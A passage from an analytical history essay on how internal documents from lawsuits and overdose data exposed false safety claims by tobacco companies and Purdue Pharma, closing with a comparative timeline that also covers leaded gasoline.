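Minnesota compared what the tobacco industry had promised the public since 1954 with what it had found and how it had handled the research, in order to establish fraud. The courts ordered the release of about 40,000 documents that the companies had claimed as privileged. They held that many had never been privileged, because they contained science rather than legal advice, and that the crime-fraud exception applied to many others. In April 1998, when the trial was almost over, the US Supreme Court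 refused to delay the release. The companies settled on 8 May, just before the case went to the jury.

### What the companies had written

Claude Teague, a Reynolds chemist, reviewed the published research on cancer in 1953, before the industry published its "Frank Statement". He concluded that studies of patients "tend to confirm the relationship" between heavy, prolonged smoking and lung cancer. The document shows that the company had received a fair summary of the evidence from its own scientist, though it reveals no secret research.

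A 1958 report is more damaging because it covers much of the industry. Three British scientists, at least one of them from British-American Tobacco, visited American cigarette companies and research bodies and asked whether people there accepted that smoking caused lung cancer. Everyone they met did, except one scientist who had no formal affiliation with a tobacco company. They added that apparently only Joseph Berkson still doubted the statistics in the United States, and that nobody thought his reasoning was sound. Forty years later, Philip Morris's chief executive, Geoffrey Bible, told the Minnesota court that he did not know whether smoking caused disease. When asked how many smokers had died from smoking, he answered, "I don't know if anybody has died".

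Tobacco companies' private and public statements about nicotine differed just as much. In 1963 Brown & Williamson's general counsel wrote that the company was "in the business of selling nicotine, an addictive drug". In April 1994 the heads of seven tobacco companies told a congressional committee under oath that they did not believe nicotine was addictive.

In 1980, an employee of the Tobacco Institute, the industry's lobbying body, explained the legal reason for the denial. Passing on a warning from the industry's law firm, the employee wrote: "We can't defend continued smoking as free choice if the person was 'addicted'."

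Lawyers chose these papers from millions because they would hurt the companies at trial, and a few striking quotations can misrepresent a large organisation. The 1958 report is less open to that objection than the others, because the visitors were trying to find out what their American colleagues believed and had no obvious reason to exaggerate.

### What the documents changed

The tobacco companies' documents did little to change minds about whether smoking causes lung cancer, but they mattered more in court. Specialists had accepted the link some forty years before the documents were disclosed, and four in five Americans believed it by 1977.

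Until the 1990s the tobacco industry had never paid a smoker's claim. Under the Minnesota settlement, the state would receive an estimated $6.1 billion over 25 years and the insurer $469 million over five. Mississippi, Florida and Texas had already settled. In November 1998 the other 46 states accepted about $206 billion over 25 years from the largest companies, which promptly raised their wholesale prices by 45 cents a pack. Smokers therefore paid much of the settlement cost, though the higher prices also discouraged smoking.

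It's hard to say how much of this money the states won because of the documents. Mississippi settled in July 1997, before the courts had released most of the disputed privileged papers. The companies were also facing lawsuits from dozens of states at once. Liggett, the smallest of the big manufacturers, had broken with the others that March by admitting that smoking causes cancer and giving papers to the states. But every other state that was suing used the set of documents that Minnesota had copied, so the evidence put pressure on the companies in those cases too.

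Minnesota's agreement also ended the Council for Tobacco Research, and the national agreement closed the Tobacco Institute and the Center for Indoor Air Research, which had funded research on second-hand smoke. In 1999, 45 years after the Frank Statement, Philip Morris acknowledged on its website an overwhelming medical consensus that smoking causes lung cancer.

The documents had more influence on the dispute over nicotine. The Surgeon General had already declared it addictive in 1988, so the scientific question was largely closed. But American law defines a drug partly by what its maker intends it to do to the body, and the files recorded those intentions. In 1969 William Dunn, a Philip Morris researcher, asked colleagues, "do we really want to tout cigarette smoke as a drug?" He thought it was one, but warned of the consequences if the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) heard them say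 so. Reynolds also took Marlboro cigarettes apart to explain their success, and concluded in 1973 that Philip Morris had made the smoke less acidic, which left more of the nicotine in a "free" form. Reynolds then set out to do the same.

The FDA relied heavily on company documents as proof of what the companies had intended when it tried to regulate cigarettes in 1996. That proof was not enough, because the Supreme Court ruled five to four in 2000 that Congress had never given the agency the power to regulate cigarettes. Congress granted that power in 2009.

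The files contained research on second-hand smoke that outside scientists had not seen. Philip Morris did some of its most sensitive work at INBIFO, a laboratory in Cologne. One of the company's senior officers described Cologne as a place to do things "which we are reluctant to do in this country". In 2005 Suzaynn Schick and Stanton Glantz of the University of California, San Francisco, used the documents to reconstruct unpublished INBIFO experiments from the 1980s. Rats had inhaled smoke from the burning tip of a cigarette, which makes up most second-hand smoke. Weight for weight, it was about four times as toxic as the smoke that smokers inhale. Other scientists had already concluded that second-hand smoke causes lung cancer, but the industry kept disputing this in public while holding evidence against its position.

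The most thorough test of the documents came in a lawsuit that the Justice Department filed in 1999 under a racketeering law. After a nine-month trial, Judge Gladys Kessler ruled in August 2006 that the main tobacco companies had conspired for decades to deceive the public about disease, addiction, "light" cigarettes, second-hand smoke and marketing to young people. Her opinion ran to more than 1,600 pages. Her finding of fraud carries more weight than the quotations in a plaintiff's brief because she made it after the companies had a full opportunity to put their papers in context.

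The judgment brought little immediate change in what smokers were told. Kessler banned labels such as "light" and ordered the companies to publish corrections, but they appealed and then argued over the wording. The first corrections appeared in newspapers in November 2017, eleven years after the judgment. Kessler also couldn't order the companies to pay the $280 billion the government wanted, because an appeals court had ruled in 2005 that the racketeering law allowed orders to prevent future wrongdoing but not orders to give up past profits.

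### Purdue's guilty plea and the Kentucky files

In May 2007 the Purdue Frederick Company, an affiliate of Purdue Pharma, pleaded guilty in federal court in Virginia to misbranding OxyContin with intent to defraud or mislead. It admitted that some employees had told doctors the drug was less addictive and less likely to be abused than other painkillers. Three executives pleaded guilty to lesser charges, and they and the company agreed to pay about $634 million in total.

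Because Purdue pleaded guilty, there was no trial, and prosecutors never laid out their evidence in open court. The public learned that Purdue had misled doctors, but not who had decided what. OxyContin remained on sale, and by 2010 it brought in about $3 billion a year. Liability came early compared with tobacco, but it did much less to discredit the product.

Purdue's internal messages emerged much later. In February 2001, as reports of overdoses spread, Richard Sackler, then Purdue's president and a member of the family that owned it, wrote that the company had to "hammer on the abusers in every way possible" and called them "reckless criminals". Massachusetts quoted the message in a lawsuit in 2019. According to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Minnesota to receive $59M more in opioid settlement dollars* (2026), Minnesota added eight Sackler family members to its own suit that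 year and alleged that they had called addicted people "scum of the earth" and later considered addiction treatment an "attractive market".

Blaming people who abused the drug helped Purdue by separating them from patients. If only criminals became addicted, Purdue could keep claiming that pain patients rarely did, however many people overdosed. Purdue replied that Massachusetts had cherry-picked from tens of millions of documents. Outsiders could not check this while the rest stayed private.

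Kentucky's lawsuit against Purdue shows how long company documents could stay private. The state sued in 2007, and its lawyers questioned Richard Sackler under oath in August 2015. That December, Purdue settled for $24 million without admitting wrongdoing. The agreement required the state to destroy its copies of millions of pages, but some records remained under seal at the Pike County courthouse. In 2016, STAT, a health news organisation, asked the judge to unseal them. He agreed within months, but Purdue appealed, and the records came out only in August 2019, after Kentucky's supreme court declined to take the case.

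Sackler's testimony leaked in February 2019. It included emails from 1997 showing that Purdue executives knew many doctors thought oxycodone, the drug in OxyContin, was weaker than morphine, when it is stronger. The executives agreed not to correct the mistake because it helped sales. Doctors could have used that information in 1997. By the time it leaked, American doctors had been prescribing fewer opioids for about seven years, so the disclosure can't have started the decline.

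### The twelve-hour claim

Judges often seal evidence because both sides ask them to. During discovery, a company agrees to hand over documents faster if the other side promises to keep them confidential, and the judge signs an order requiring this. When the case settles, the injured party gets money and the documents stay confidential. Doctors and patients might benefit most from the evidence, but nobody in the courtroom represents them. Glantz makes a similar complaint about opioid makers in *More truth about the opioid industry*, writing that they paid settlements that were small by their standards and that the lawyers never forced them to make their internal documents public.

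OxyContin's main selling point was that one pill controlled pain for twelve hours, while older drugs had to be taken every four to six. If the effect wears off after eight hours, a patient who follows the label spends four hours in pain, and possibly in withdrawal, before the next pill brings relief. That cycle may encourage addiction.

West Virginia sued Purdue in 2001, partly over its claim that an OxyContin pill relieved pain for twelve hours, and collected internal documents about it. Purdue settled for $10 million in 2004, just before the trial, and the evidence stayed sealed. In 2016 the *Los Angeles Times* published an investigation based on thousands of pages of confidential Purdue papers and other records. It reported that Purdue had known before the drug went on sale that many patients did not get twelve hours of relief. In an early trial on women recovering from surgery, about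 half needed more medication before the twelve hours were up. When doctors began prescribing the pills every eight hours, Purdue told its sales staff to persuade them to return to twelve, if necessary by prescribing stronger pills, which carry a higher risk of overdose.

Purdue answered that the FDA had approved twelve-hour dosing and that the evidence supported it. The agency had analysed the surgery trial, so sealing did not hide every relevant fact. But an ordinary doctor was unlikely to read regulatory files, and those files would not have shown how the company was instructing its sales force. The newspaper report came twelve years after the West Virginia settlement. Purdue's arrangement was not unusual. In 2019 Reuters found that judges had sealed evidence bearing on public health and safety in about half of the 115 largest product cases of the previous twenty years.

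### Purdue's thirty million documents

Purdue filed for bankruptcy in September 2019, with thousands of lawsuits pending. Under a plan that a judge approved in 2021, it would have opened a public archive with about 13.7 million documents and later expanded it to tens of millions. Purdue Pharma (2021) said the archive would be much larger than the whole tobacco collection. But the plan also shielded the Sacklers from lawsuits by people who had not agreed to it. The Supreme Court ruled in June 2024 that bankruptcy law did not allow this, which ended the plan, including its promise to release the documents.

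A new $7.4 billion settlement took effect on 1 May 2026. The Sacklers paid more than $1.5 billion that day and Purdue paid about $900 million. The family can never again sell opioids in the United States. Purdue's business has passed to a new company, Knoa Pharma, which is not allowed to market opioids.

Purdue Pharma's *Eighteenth Amended Joint Chapter 11 Plan of Reorganization* (2025) requires the company to supply more than 13 million documents (over 100 million pages) from earlier cases, and an estimated 20 million more that it had collected but never turned over. They come from the files of more than 200 people, including every Sackler who sat on the board or worked at the company. For comparison, the UCSF Industry Documents Library held about 22.5 million documents from all industries at the end of 2024, just over 4 million of them about opioids, according to its *January 2025 Updates*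 (2025).

The public will have to wait for much of this. Reviewers working for Purdue or its successor trust must first remove medical details, home addresses and some trade secrets, and the plan calls for their best efforts to finish within twelve months, by May 2027. They may not black out the names of executives, employees or prescribing doctors, and sales tactics generally do not count as trade secrets. A volunteer board oversees the work, with a budget of $39 million. Creditors had named its 14 members by early May 2026, and nobody who has worked for Purdue may serve on it.

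Purdue also agreed to give up its privilege over hundreds of thousands of documents, mostly from before May 2014. These include legal advice on marketing, dealings with the FDA and whether the company was complying with its 2007 agreements. They could explain why the guilty plea changed so little. A trust will hold them until six years after the settlement took effect or six months after major litigation ends, whichever comes first, so some may not appear before 2032. Other privileged papers will never enter the archive, and the Sacklers can withhold papers about their own finances.

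Disagreements over the settlement have continued. Richard Sackler and Lin Gao asked the bankruptcy court to enforce its terms, and the case tracker ElevenFlo listed a hearing on their motion for 28 October 2026.

### What discovery needs before it can work

Discovery requires a plaintiff who has been harmed, or has paid for the harm, and who can identify the company responsible, so it can test a safety claim only after the harm has occurred. The need to identify a company also helps explain why leaded gasoline never produced a case like Minnesota's. A child with lead in their blood could not tell whose fuel it had come from, or how much had come from paint.

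The injured party then needs a court that will hear the claim. In 1992 the Supreme Court ruled in the Cipollone case that the federal law requiring warnings on cigarette packets blocked some claims that the makers had failed to warn smokers after 1969. Public health officials had wanted those warnings, but the law requiring them partly protected the industry from lawsuits. Bankruptcy can also interrupt claims. Purdue's filing in 2019 halted the suits against it, and most never reached a jury.

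A court also can't order a company to produce what no longer exists. Minnesota's lawyers found handwritten notes in the files of Thomas Osdene, a senior research official at Philip Morris, about sending all documents to Cologne. He wrote that important papers could go to his home, where he would "act on them and destroy". When asked about the notes under oath, Osdene invoked his right not to incriminate himself. Nobody can say how much he or anyone else destroyed, so even 35 million pages may leave out some of the worst evidence. Purdue, by contrast, had preserved emails going back to the 1990s, under policies in force for more than twenty years.

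Someone has to make the documents public and keep them available. Minnesota's tobacco settlement kept a warehouse of company documents in Minneapolis open to any researcher, and UCSF put tobacco documents online. By the end of 2024, 1,209 publications had cited UCSF's industry archives. When the warehouse closed in 2021, UCSF's archivists discovered that their collection lacked some of its files and videos. The Minnesota Historical Society had to search for and digitise the missing material, which the archivists were still adding in 2024, a quarter of a century after the state won its release.

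## Visible deaths: why the opioid claim outlived its first victims

Purdue kept its emails private for years, but overdose deaths were visible without them. Opioids slow breathing, and a large enough dose stops it, usually within hours. OxyContin went on sale in 1996, yet American opioid prescribing kept rising until 2012. The claim that these drugs were safe therefore lasted much longer than the speed of the deaths would suggest.

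### Certificates that could not name the drug

*Prescription Drugs* (2003), a report by the GAO, Congress's audit office, dates the first reports of OxyContin abuse to early 2000. By then, people in several places had noticed that overall drug deaths were rising. *Increasing deaths from opioid analgesics in the United States* (Paulozzi, Budnitz and Xi, 2006) later compiled these local counts. Drug deaths rose 373% in Maine between 1997 and 2002, and accidental drug deaths rose 111% in North Carolina between 1997 and 2001. In King County, Washington, which includes Seattle, deaths from opiates rose 143% during the 1990s.

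All these counts mixed legal drugs with illegal ones, so anyone who trusted prescription opioids could blame heroin or cocaine. The national figures had the same problem until 1999, because the codes officials used to classify deaths put heroin and prescription opioids in the same category. For OxyContin's first three years on the market, nobody could have found the number of prescription opioid deaths in the national files.

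It was harder still to connect a death to one company's product. A laboratory can find oxycodone in a body, but several brands contain it. The Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) asked 775 medical examiners for their reports on oxycodone deaths since the start of 2000. Older pills such as Percocet and Percodan combine oxycodone with acetaminophen or aspirin, so the agency discarded every case in which the examiner had found either. HealthDay reported that this left 110 deaths that OxyContin had caused or contributed to, including 33 that the DEA attributed to OxyContin alone. The method would have missed anyone who took OxyContin and also took aspirin or acetaminophen for a headache. It could also have counted someone who took a different pill containing only oxycodone.

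GAO concluded in 2003 that it could not tell whether the growth in OxyContin prescriptions had led to more abuse. It described the data on abuse as "not reliable, comprehensive, or timely", in a passage that Drug Policy Facts reproduces. A Purdue spokesman responded that there was no "clear indication that our marketing has led to diversion and abuse", according to KFF Health News' *Purdue Pharma Made Improper Claims Regarding Painkiller OxyContin, GAO Report Says*. (Diversion means that a prescription drug reaches people it was not meant for.) He was right that no clear link had been shown, but nobody had kept the records needed to show one. Purdue regularly studied individual doctors' prescribing to plan its marketing, but GAO found that the company had been slow to search the same data for signs of abuse.

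### Thirty-two injured workers

Washington State runs its own insurance fund for people hurt at work, so its officials could check a worker's death against the prescriptions the state had paid for. Gary Franklin, medical director of the department that runs the fund, and his colleagues did this for 1996 to 2002 and published the results in 2005. They found 32 deaths that were definitely or probably accidental overdoses of prescription opioids.

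They also found that doctors were prescribing stronger drugs at higher doses. Because opioids differ in strength, researchers convert each dose into the amount of morphine that would relieve the same pain. For example, 7.5 milligrams of hydromorphone count as 30 milligrams of morphine. Among workers taking long-acting opioids, the average daily dose had risen by half, to the equivalent of 132 milligrams of morphine.

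Franklin's study found only thirty-two deaths in seven years and had no comparison group, so it could not show how much the higher doses had added to the risk. But these people had been injured at work and the state knew what their doctors had prescribed, which made it difficult to dismiss them as street users. The University of Washington's *Opioids and injured workers* calls them the first prescription opioid deaths reported in the country. The DEA's count shows that this can't be literally true, but Franklin's study was new because it started from patients and their prescriptions.

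Franklin also led a group of medical directors from state agencies that issued a guideline on opioids for chronic pain in 2007. It advised doctors to seek a specialist's opinion before prescribing more than 120 milligrams a day to a patient who was not improving. By then the state's deaths from accidental overdoses of prescription narcotics had risen more than 800% since 1995, according to Occupational Health & Safety's *Washington State Officials Offer Guidelines for Prescribing Narcotics* (2007). By 2010 the Washington researchers had reported that deaths were beginning to fall and that fewer injured workers were becoming long-term users. Some of those researchers had helped write the guideline, so they were partly judging their own work.

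### Deaths that followed sales

In 1999 new codes allowed researchers to separate prescription opioids from heroin in the national data. Leonard Paulozzi and two colleagues at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) used the codes to study deaths from accidental drug poisoning. The number of these deaths with a prescription opioid listed on the certificate rose from 2,891 in 1999 to 5,528 in 2002. That year, cocaine appeared on 3,909 certificates and heroin on 1,937.

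The researchers then compared the deaths with the DEA's records of how much of each drug manufacturers and distributors had sold.

| Type of opioid | Change in poisonings, 1999–2002 | Change in sales, 1999–2002 |
|---|---|---|
| Oxycodone, hydrocodone, morphine and similar drugs | +57% | +70% |
| Fentanyl and meperidine | +104% | +118% |
| Methadone | +213% | +175% through pharmacies and similar outlets, +43% through addiction clinics |

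Methadone is the most informative of these because doctors use it both for pain and to treat heroin addiction. Methadone deaths rose nearly five times as fast as the supply to addiction clinics. Their growth was much closer to that of pharmacy sales, which mostly reflected prescriptions for pain. This suggests that the extra deaths did not come mainly from addiction treatment.

Comparing national totals can't show whether the people who died had been prescribed the opioids. Paulozzi and his colleagues thought many had not. Most of those who died were middle-aged men, whereas people with chronic pain are more often women and older. About a fifth had also taken heroin or cocaine, and medical examiners in some states found that most victims had a history of substance abuse and no prescription for the opioid that killed them.

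The paper appeared in July 2006, more than three years after the last death in its data. In 2006, nearly 14,000 American deaths involved prescription opioids.

### How the deaths were explained away

Joranson and Gilson (2006) replied in the same issue of the journal, in *Wanted*, that the figures did not explain how prescribing was connected to the deaths. They thought that much of the abuse came from recreational and street users, and that publicity about a simple association could frighten doctors into leaving patients in pain. Both worked at a University of Wisconsin centre that had received money from opioid manufacturers, which is a reason to check their arguments but doesn't refute them.

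They pointed to theft as one way that pills could reach users without a doctor's involvement. A database covering fewer than half the states showed that thieves took 2 million doses of six strong opioids in 2003, mostly from pharmacies. But doctors had written about 29 million prescriptions for oxycodone alone in 2002. Even at only 20 pills each, that makes 580 million pills. The recorded thefts equal about a third of 1% of that number, and tripling them to allow for the missing states would bring them to only about 1%. Theft could explain some of the deaths, but prescribed pills were a far larger possible source.

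Purdue's president had urged his company to blame abusers, and doing so kept these deaths from counting as evidence against the claim about pain patients. The deaths did show that putting so many pills into circulation was dangerous, but nobody had promised that it was safe.

Other drugs in the body provided another explanation for the deaths. *Oxycodone involvement in drug abuse deaths* (2003), co-written by a Purdue executive, classified more than 900 oxycodone deaths as drug abuse deaths and found that about 97% of those involved at least one other drug. Independent researchers saw the same pattern, though it was less extreme. Sharp and Melnik (2015), in *Poisoning Deaths Involving Opioid Analgesics*, found that 70.7% of deaths involving prescription opioids in New York State in 2012 also involved another drug, most often a benzodiazepine (a sedative such as Valium).

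Opioids and benzodiazepines both slow breathing, so a person may survive either one alone and die from the combination. The opioid still contributed to that death. Patients in pain were often anxious or sleepless, so doctors could expect many of them to take sedatives too. Judge Wright had rejected a similar argument from leaded gasoline manufacturers, who claimed the government could limit lead from exhaust only if it was dangerous by itself.

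Critics were right that death certificates were unreliable. An opioid found in the body might not have caused the death, and Joranson and Gilson cited a government report on how hard it was to tell whether methadone had caused a death. But many certificates also left drugs out, listing only "drug overdose", and the number of accidental poisonings with no drug specified rose by 61% between 1999 and 2002. Ruhm (2016), in *Drug poisoning deaths in the United States, 1999–2012*, estimated what the certificates would have shown if each had named at least one drug. In 2012 officials recorded prescription opioids in 38.6% of fatal drug poisonings, and Ruhm's adjusted figure was 54.3%. Defenders of opioids could cite poor records as a reason to doubt the death toll, but Ruhm's estimate suggests the records understated it.

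Even a perfect count of deaths would not have shown how dangerous opioids were for patients, because nobody knew how many patients there were or how many of the dead had been patients. Around 2010, researchers estimated that more than 8 million American adults were taking opioids long-term. If all of the nearly 14,000 deaths in 2006 had been among those adults, about one in 570 would have died that year. But according to NEJM Clinician, only 44% of people who died of opioid overdoses had received prescriptions for the drug. That would lower the figure to about one in 1,300, and some of those patients would have been short-term users. Doctors had no reliable death rate to compare with the rate of about one in 3,000 in Porter and Jick's letter, which measured addiction rather than death.

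### Counting overdoses among patients

In *Opioid prescriptions for chronic pain and overdose* (January 2010), Kate Dunn, Michael Von Korff and their colleagues reported an overdose rate for patients prescribed opioids for chronic pain. The 9,940 patients belonged to a Washington State health plan and had received at least three opioid prescriptions within 90 days for pain not caused by cancer. The researchers calculated each patient's average daily dose from pharmacy records and confirmed overdoses from medical files. Over an average of three and a half years, they found 51 overdoses, six of them fatal.

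Patients on 1 to 20 milligrams a day overdosed at a rate of 0.2% a year, compared with 0.7% for those on 50 to 99 milligrams and 1.8% for those on 100 or more. At the highest rate, about one patient in eleven would overdose within five years. After adjusting for other differences between the patients, the researchers estimated that the highest group's risk was 8.9 times the lowest group's, but there were so few overdoses that the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 4 to 20.

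In Group Health Research Institute's *Higher opioid dose linked to overdose risk in chronic pain patients* (2010), Von Korff said his results suggested that many overdoses might occur "among people using prescribed opioids". Some studies had suggested the usual explanation, that overdoses mostly happened to abusers or people who got the drugs elsewhere. The researchers noted suicide attempts or drug abuse in only a minority of the overdoses. Most overdoses happened at low or medium doses, because far more patients were taking those.

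Two larger studies of deaths followed in April 2011. *Association between opioid prescribing patterns and opioid overdose-related deaths* (2011) used a case-cohort design, which compares everyone who suffered an outcome with a random sample of the population they came from. It compared all 750 patients of the veterans' health system who died of accidental prescription opioid overdoses between 2004 and 2008 with 154,684 others who had received opioids for pain.

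*Opioid Dose and Drug-Related Mortality in Patients With Nonmalignant Pain* (2011) began with 607,156 people in Ontario who got opioids through the public drug plan. Tara Gomes and her colleagues matched 498 who had died of opioid-related causes with 1,714 living patients of similar age, sex and health who were also taking opioids, then compared the two groups' doses.

| Patients | Overdoses or deaths | Higher dose compared with under about 20 mg a day | Relative risk |
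|---|---|---|---|
| Washington health plan | 51 overdoses, 6 fatal | 100 mg or more | 8.9 |
| US veterans with chronic pain | 750 deaths in the whole study | 100 mg or more | 7.2 |
| Ontario drug plan | 498 deaths | 200 mg or more | 2.9 |

Higher doses might not have caused all of this extra risk. Doctors raise the dose for patients in worse pain, who may also be more depressed or in poorer health, and some patients get larger prescriptions because they are already taking more than they should. The Ontario researchers made the most thorough attempt to account for this, adjusting for sedatives, antidepressants, and the number of doctors and pharmacies each patient used, which probably helps explain why their ratio was the smallest. The Colorado Department of Labor and Employment rated the study as high quality but noted that it couldn't detect pills patients had bought illegally. Coroners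 had found benzodiazepines in 60.4% of the dead, yet the link with opioid dose remained after the adjustment.

The risk also rose with the dose both among the veterans with a diagnosed substance use disorder (4.5 times as high at 100 milligrams or more) and among those with chronic pain (7.2 times as high). If abuse alone explained the deaths, the prescribed dose should have mattered much less for those with chronic pain. Doctors already knew that higher doses of opioids suppress breathing more, so a causal link was plausible before anyone ran the studies.

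The average risk remained low. About one in 2,500 veterans treated with opioids died of an overdose during the study. A doctor could have treated hundreds of patients without seeing a fatal overdose and reasonably concluded from experience that the drugs were safe. The danger was concentrated among patients on high doses. In a second Ontario study by Gomes, Juurlink and colleagues (2011), 1.63 of every 1,000 patients on moderate doses died of opioid-related causes within two years, compared with 7.92 per 1,000 on high doses. Sales representatives had taught doctors that opioids had no maximum dose and that they should prescribe more when a drug stopped working.

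### The turn in prescribing

In November 2011, CDC's *Vital Signs* reported that overdose deaths involving prescription opioids exceeded those involving heroin and cocaine combined. Chen, Hedegaard and Warner (2013) reported in *QuickStats* that yearly deaths involving prescription opioids had risen from 4,030 in 1999 to 16,651 in 2010. These totals are higher than Paulozzi's partly because they include suicides and deaths of uncertain intent.

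Some states had already acted without waiting for better studies. In Florida, deaths involving oxycodone rose 265% between 2003 and 2009, and some pain clinics did little except sell pills. The state made clinics register in January 2010. Police and federal agents began raiding them in February 2011, and that July the state barred doctors from dispensing the drugs themselves. *Decline in Drug Overdose Deaths After State Policy Changes* reports that the state's overdose deaths fell between 2010 and 2012, and that the death rate for oxycodone fell by about half. Purdue had also replaced OxyContin in 2010 with a version that was harder to crush, so the decline wasn't due to the clinic laws alone.

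Opioid prescribing peaked nationally in 2012, when doctors wrote more than 250 million prescriptions. By 2020 the prescribing rate had fallen 44%, according to *Opioid prescriptions for individuals receiving workers' compensation in Michigan* (Rosenman and Wang, 2022).

CDC didn't publish its national guideline until March 2016, so the guideline can't have started the decline. It advised family doctors to try other treatments for chronic pain first and to start opioids at the lowest effective dose. It also advised them to reconsider the benefits and risks at 50 milligrams a day, and to avoid 90 milligrams or justify it carefully. These thresholds came largely from the dose studies. Medical opinion had changed a great deal by then. In *Curbing prescription opioid dependency* (Anderson, 2017), Debra Houry, who directed CDC's injury centre, said that doctors of her generation had trained without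 knowing how addictive the drugs were, and that better evidence now showed long-term prescribing was unsafe.

Nobody had properly tested whether opioids worked better than safer painkillers over a long period. Most trials had lasted weeks, although patients took the drugs for years. In March 2018, Erin Krebs and her colleagues at the veterans' health system in Minneapolis published the first year-long comparison, the SPACE trial. They randomly assigned 240 patients with chronic back pain or arthritis of the hip or knee to opioids or to non-opioid medicines, starting with acetaminophen or anti-inflammatory drugs. In both groups, doctors could change the drug or dose to suit the patient.

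After twelve months, the patients rated how much pain interfered with their lives on a scale from 0 to 10. The average was 3.4 with opioids and 3.3 without, which is not a meaningful difference. Pain itself was slightly worse in the opioid group, at 4.0 against 3.5, and those patients reported about twice as many side effects. The patients knew which drugs they were taking, but people usually expect opioids to be stronger, so any bias from this should have favoured the opioid group.

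The trial was too small to measure addiction or death. It still mattered to the safety claim, because doctors accept a dangerous drug if it helps enough, and even a small risk of death is harder to justify when acetaminophen or ibuprofen works just as well. The result applies best to people considering opioids for the first time, because Krebs excluded patients already taking them long-term. It may also apply less well to women, since most of her patients were men.

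The trial appeared 22 years after OxyContin went on sale and six years after prescribing peaked, by which time the deaths had forced the change its results supported.

### The claim ended and the deaths continued

American consumption of prescription opioids fell 10.3% between 2012 and 2015, while overdose deaths rose 67.7% between 2014 and 2017, according to *Recent changes in trends of opioid overdose deaths in North America*. Heroin deaths began rising sharply in the late 2000s. From 2013, dealers increasingly sold illegally made fentanyl, which is far stronger than heroin and easy to mix into other drugs.

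The rate at which Michigan pharmacies dispensed opioids fell by almost half between 2012 and 2020, and the state's deaths from prescription opioids dropped from 678 in 2016 to 454 in 2019. But Michigan had 2,385 drug overdose deaths in 2019, and its opioid deaths rose 16.2% the next year. In Washington, which had warned doctors about high doses nine years before CDC did, 14,239 residents aged 16 to 65 died of drug overdoses between 2014 and 2023, according to *Suicide and Drug Overdose Mortality Among Washington State Workers*. Nationwide, roughly 500,000 people died of opioid-related causes between 2016 and mid-2023.

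Researchers disagree about how far the restrictions drove people to heroin. Many heroin users had started with prescription pills, and in one sample of young New Yorkers the switch to heroin took less than four years on average. People dependent on pills had a strong reason to find a substitute when the supply shrank. But heroin was becoming cheaper and purer at the same time, as *The Opioid/Overdose Crisis as a Dialectics of Pain, Despair, and One-Sided Struggle* points out, and heroin deaths were already rising before prescribing peaked. The same article cites evidence that American overdose deaths had grown along a fairly smooth curve since 1979, while the drugs responsible kept changing. This suggests demand for drugs, which unemployment and despair may have increased, would have caused many deaths even without OxyContin.

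The safety claim may still have done considerable harm. By the time doctors stopped believing it, many patients were already dependent on opioids, and correcting the doctors could not undo their dependence.

### Did the correction go too far?

CDC meant its 2016 guideline as advice for family doctors, but insurers, pharmacies and state legislatures turned its numbers into fixed limits. Some doctors abruptly cut off patients who had taken high doses for years. Dependent patients who suddenly lose their opioids go into withdrawal and may turn to illegal drugs. In April 2019 the FDA warned that sudden cuts had led to serious withdrawal, uncontrolled pain and suicide. The experts who wrote the guideline complained the same month that people were misapplying it.

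In a 2021 study, Alicia Agnoli and her colleagues at the University of California, Davis, examined the records of 113,618 patients on stable, fairly high opioid doses. Patients whose doctors reduced the dose had 9.3 episodes of overdose or withdrawal per 100 patients a year, compared with 5.5 among those whose doctors did not. Mental health crises were more than twice as common in the first group. Like the studies of high doses, this one has a weakness, because doctors may be more likely to reduce the dose when a patient is already in trouble. Anyone who accepts the earlier studies as a reason for caution should take these results seriously too.

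The CDC revised the guideline in November 2022. It removed the numerical thresholds from its main recommendations, told doctors not to treat its advice as an inflexible standard, and warned against stopping opioids abruptly unless a patient's life was in danger. It still advised doctors to prefer other treatments for most chronic pain. Joranson and Gilson were right in 2006 that alarm about overdoses could hurt patients in pain, but they underestimated how many patients opioid prescribing was putting at risk.

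### When deaths persuade

The deaths of workers making tetraethyl lead in October 1924 turned cities against leaded gasoline within weeks. The men had fallen ill within days of each other at one plant that made one chemical, and reporters could count them. The manufacturers saved their product by arguing that only the concentrated additive was dangerous. Purdue later argued in much the same way that OxyContin was dangerous only to abusers. In both cases the makers could not deny the deaths, but they could say that the victims had not used the product as ordinary customers did.

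Cigarettes caused no sudden cluster of deaths like the one at the Bayway plant. Lung cancer usually appeared decades after a person began to smoke. By then the patient might have smoked several brands and breathed city air for a lifetime, so a doctor could not tell from one case whether smoking was to blame. The delay also meant that cigarettes could become a national habit before there were many victims.

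Deaths can overturn a safety claim when they come soon after people use the product, investigators can trace them to its recommended use, and somebody counts both the dead and the people exposed. Opioid deaths came quickly, but investigators did not trace them to ordinary patients until Franklin's study in 2005. The first overdose rate among patients on long-term opioids came in 2010, fourteen years after OxyContin's launch.

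Much of that delay was avoidable. Dunn and her colleagues used pharmacy and medical records that went back to 1997. One health plan would have had too few overdoses by 2000 to show clearly whether they were linked to dose, but the veterans' health system alone recorded 750 deaths in five years. If researchers had combined the records of several large insurers from the start, they could probably have found the link years before prescribing peaked.

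## Which force did what: order, delay, money and retaliation

Doctors began prescribing fewer opioids about two years after researchers first measured overdose rates among pain patients. After the first large studies of smoking, it took 27 years for four in five Americans to accept that cigarettes cause lung cancer. The bracketed numbers in the table below are years after the first strong evidence that a product harmed ordinary people, with a minus sign for events before that evidence.

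| | Leaded gasoline | Cigarettes | Prescription opioids |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety claim takes hold | 1926 | 1954 | 1996 |
| Earlier warning | 1965, Patterson's article | 1930s, Roffo's rabbits | 2005, Franklin's 32 deaths |
| First strong evidence of harm to ordinary people | 1979, lead in children's teeth | 1950, hospital patients | 2010, overdose rates by dose |
| Specialist agreement | 1993 (+14) | 1957 (+7) | 2016 (+6) |
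| Practitioner and public belief | No comparable polls | 1977, four in five Americans (+27) | 2012, prescribing peaks (+2) |
| Binding rules | 1973, health rule (−6); 1996, ban for road vehicles (+17) | 1966, packet warnings (+16); 2009, FDA authority (+59) | 2011, Florida stops doctors dispensing (+1) |
| Liability | No major judgment or settlement over the fuel | 1998, national settlement (+48) | 2007, Purdue's guilty plea (−3); 2026, settlement takes effect (+16) |

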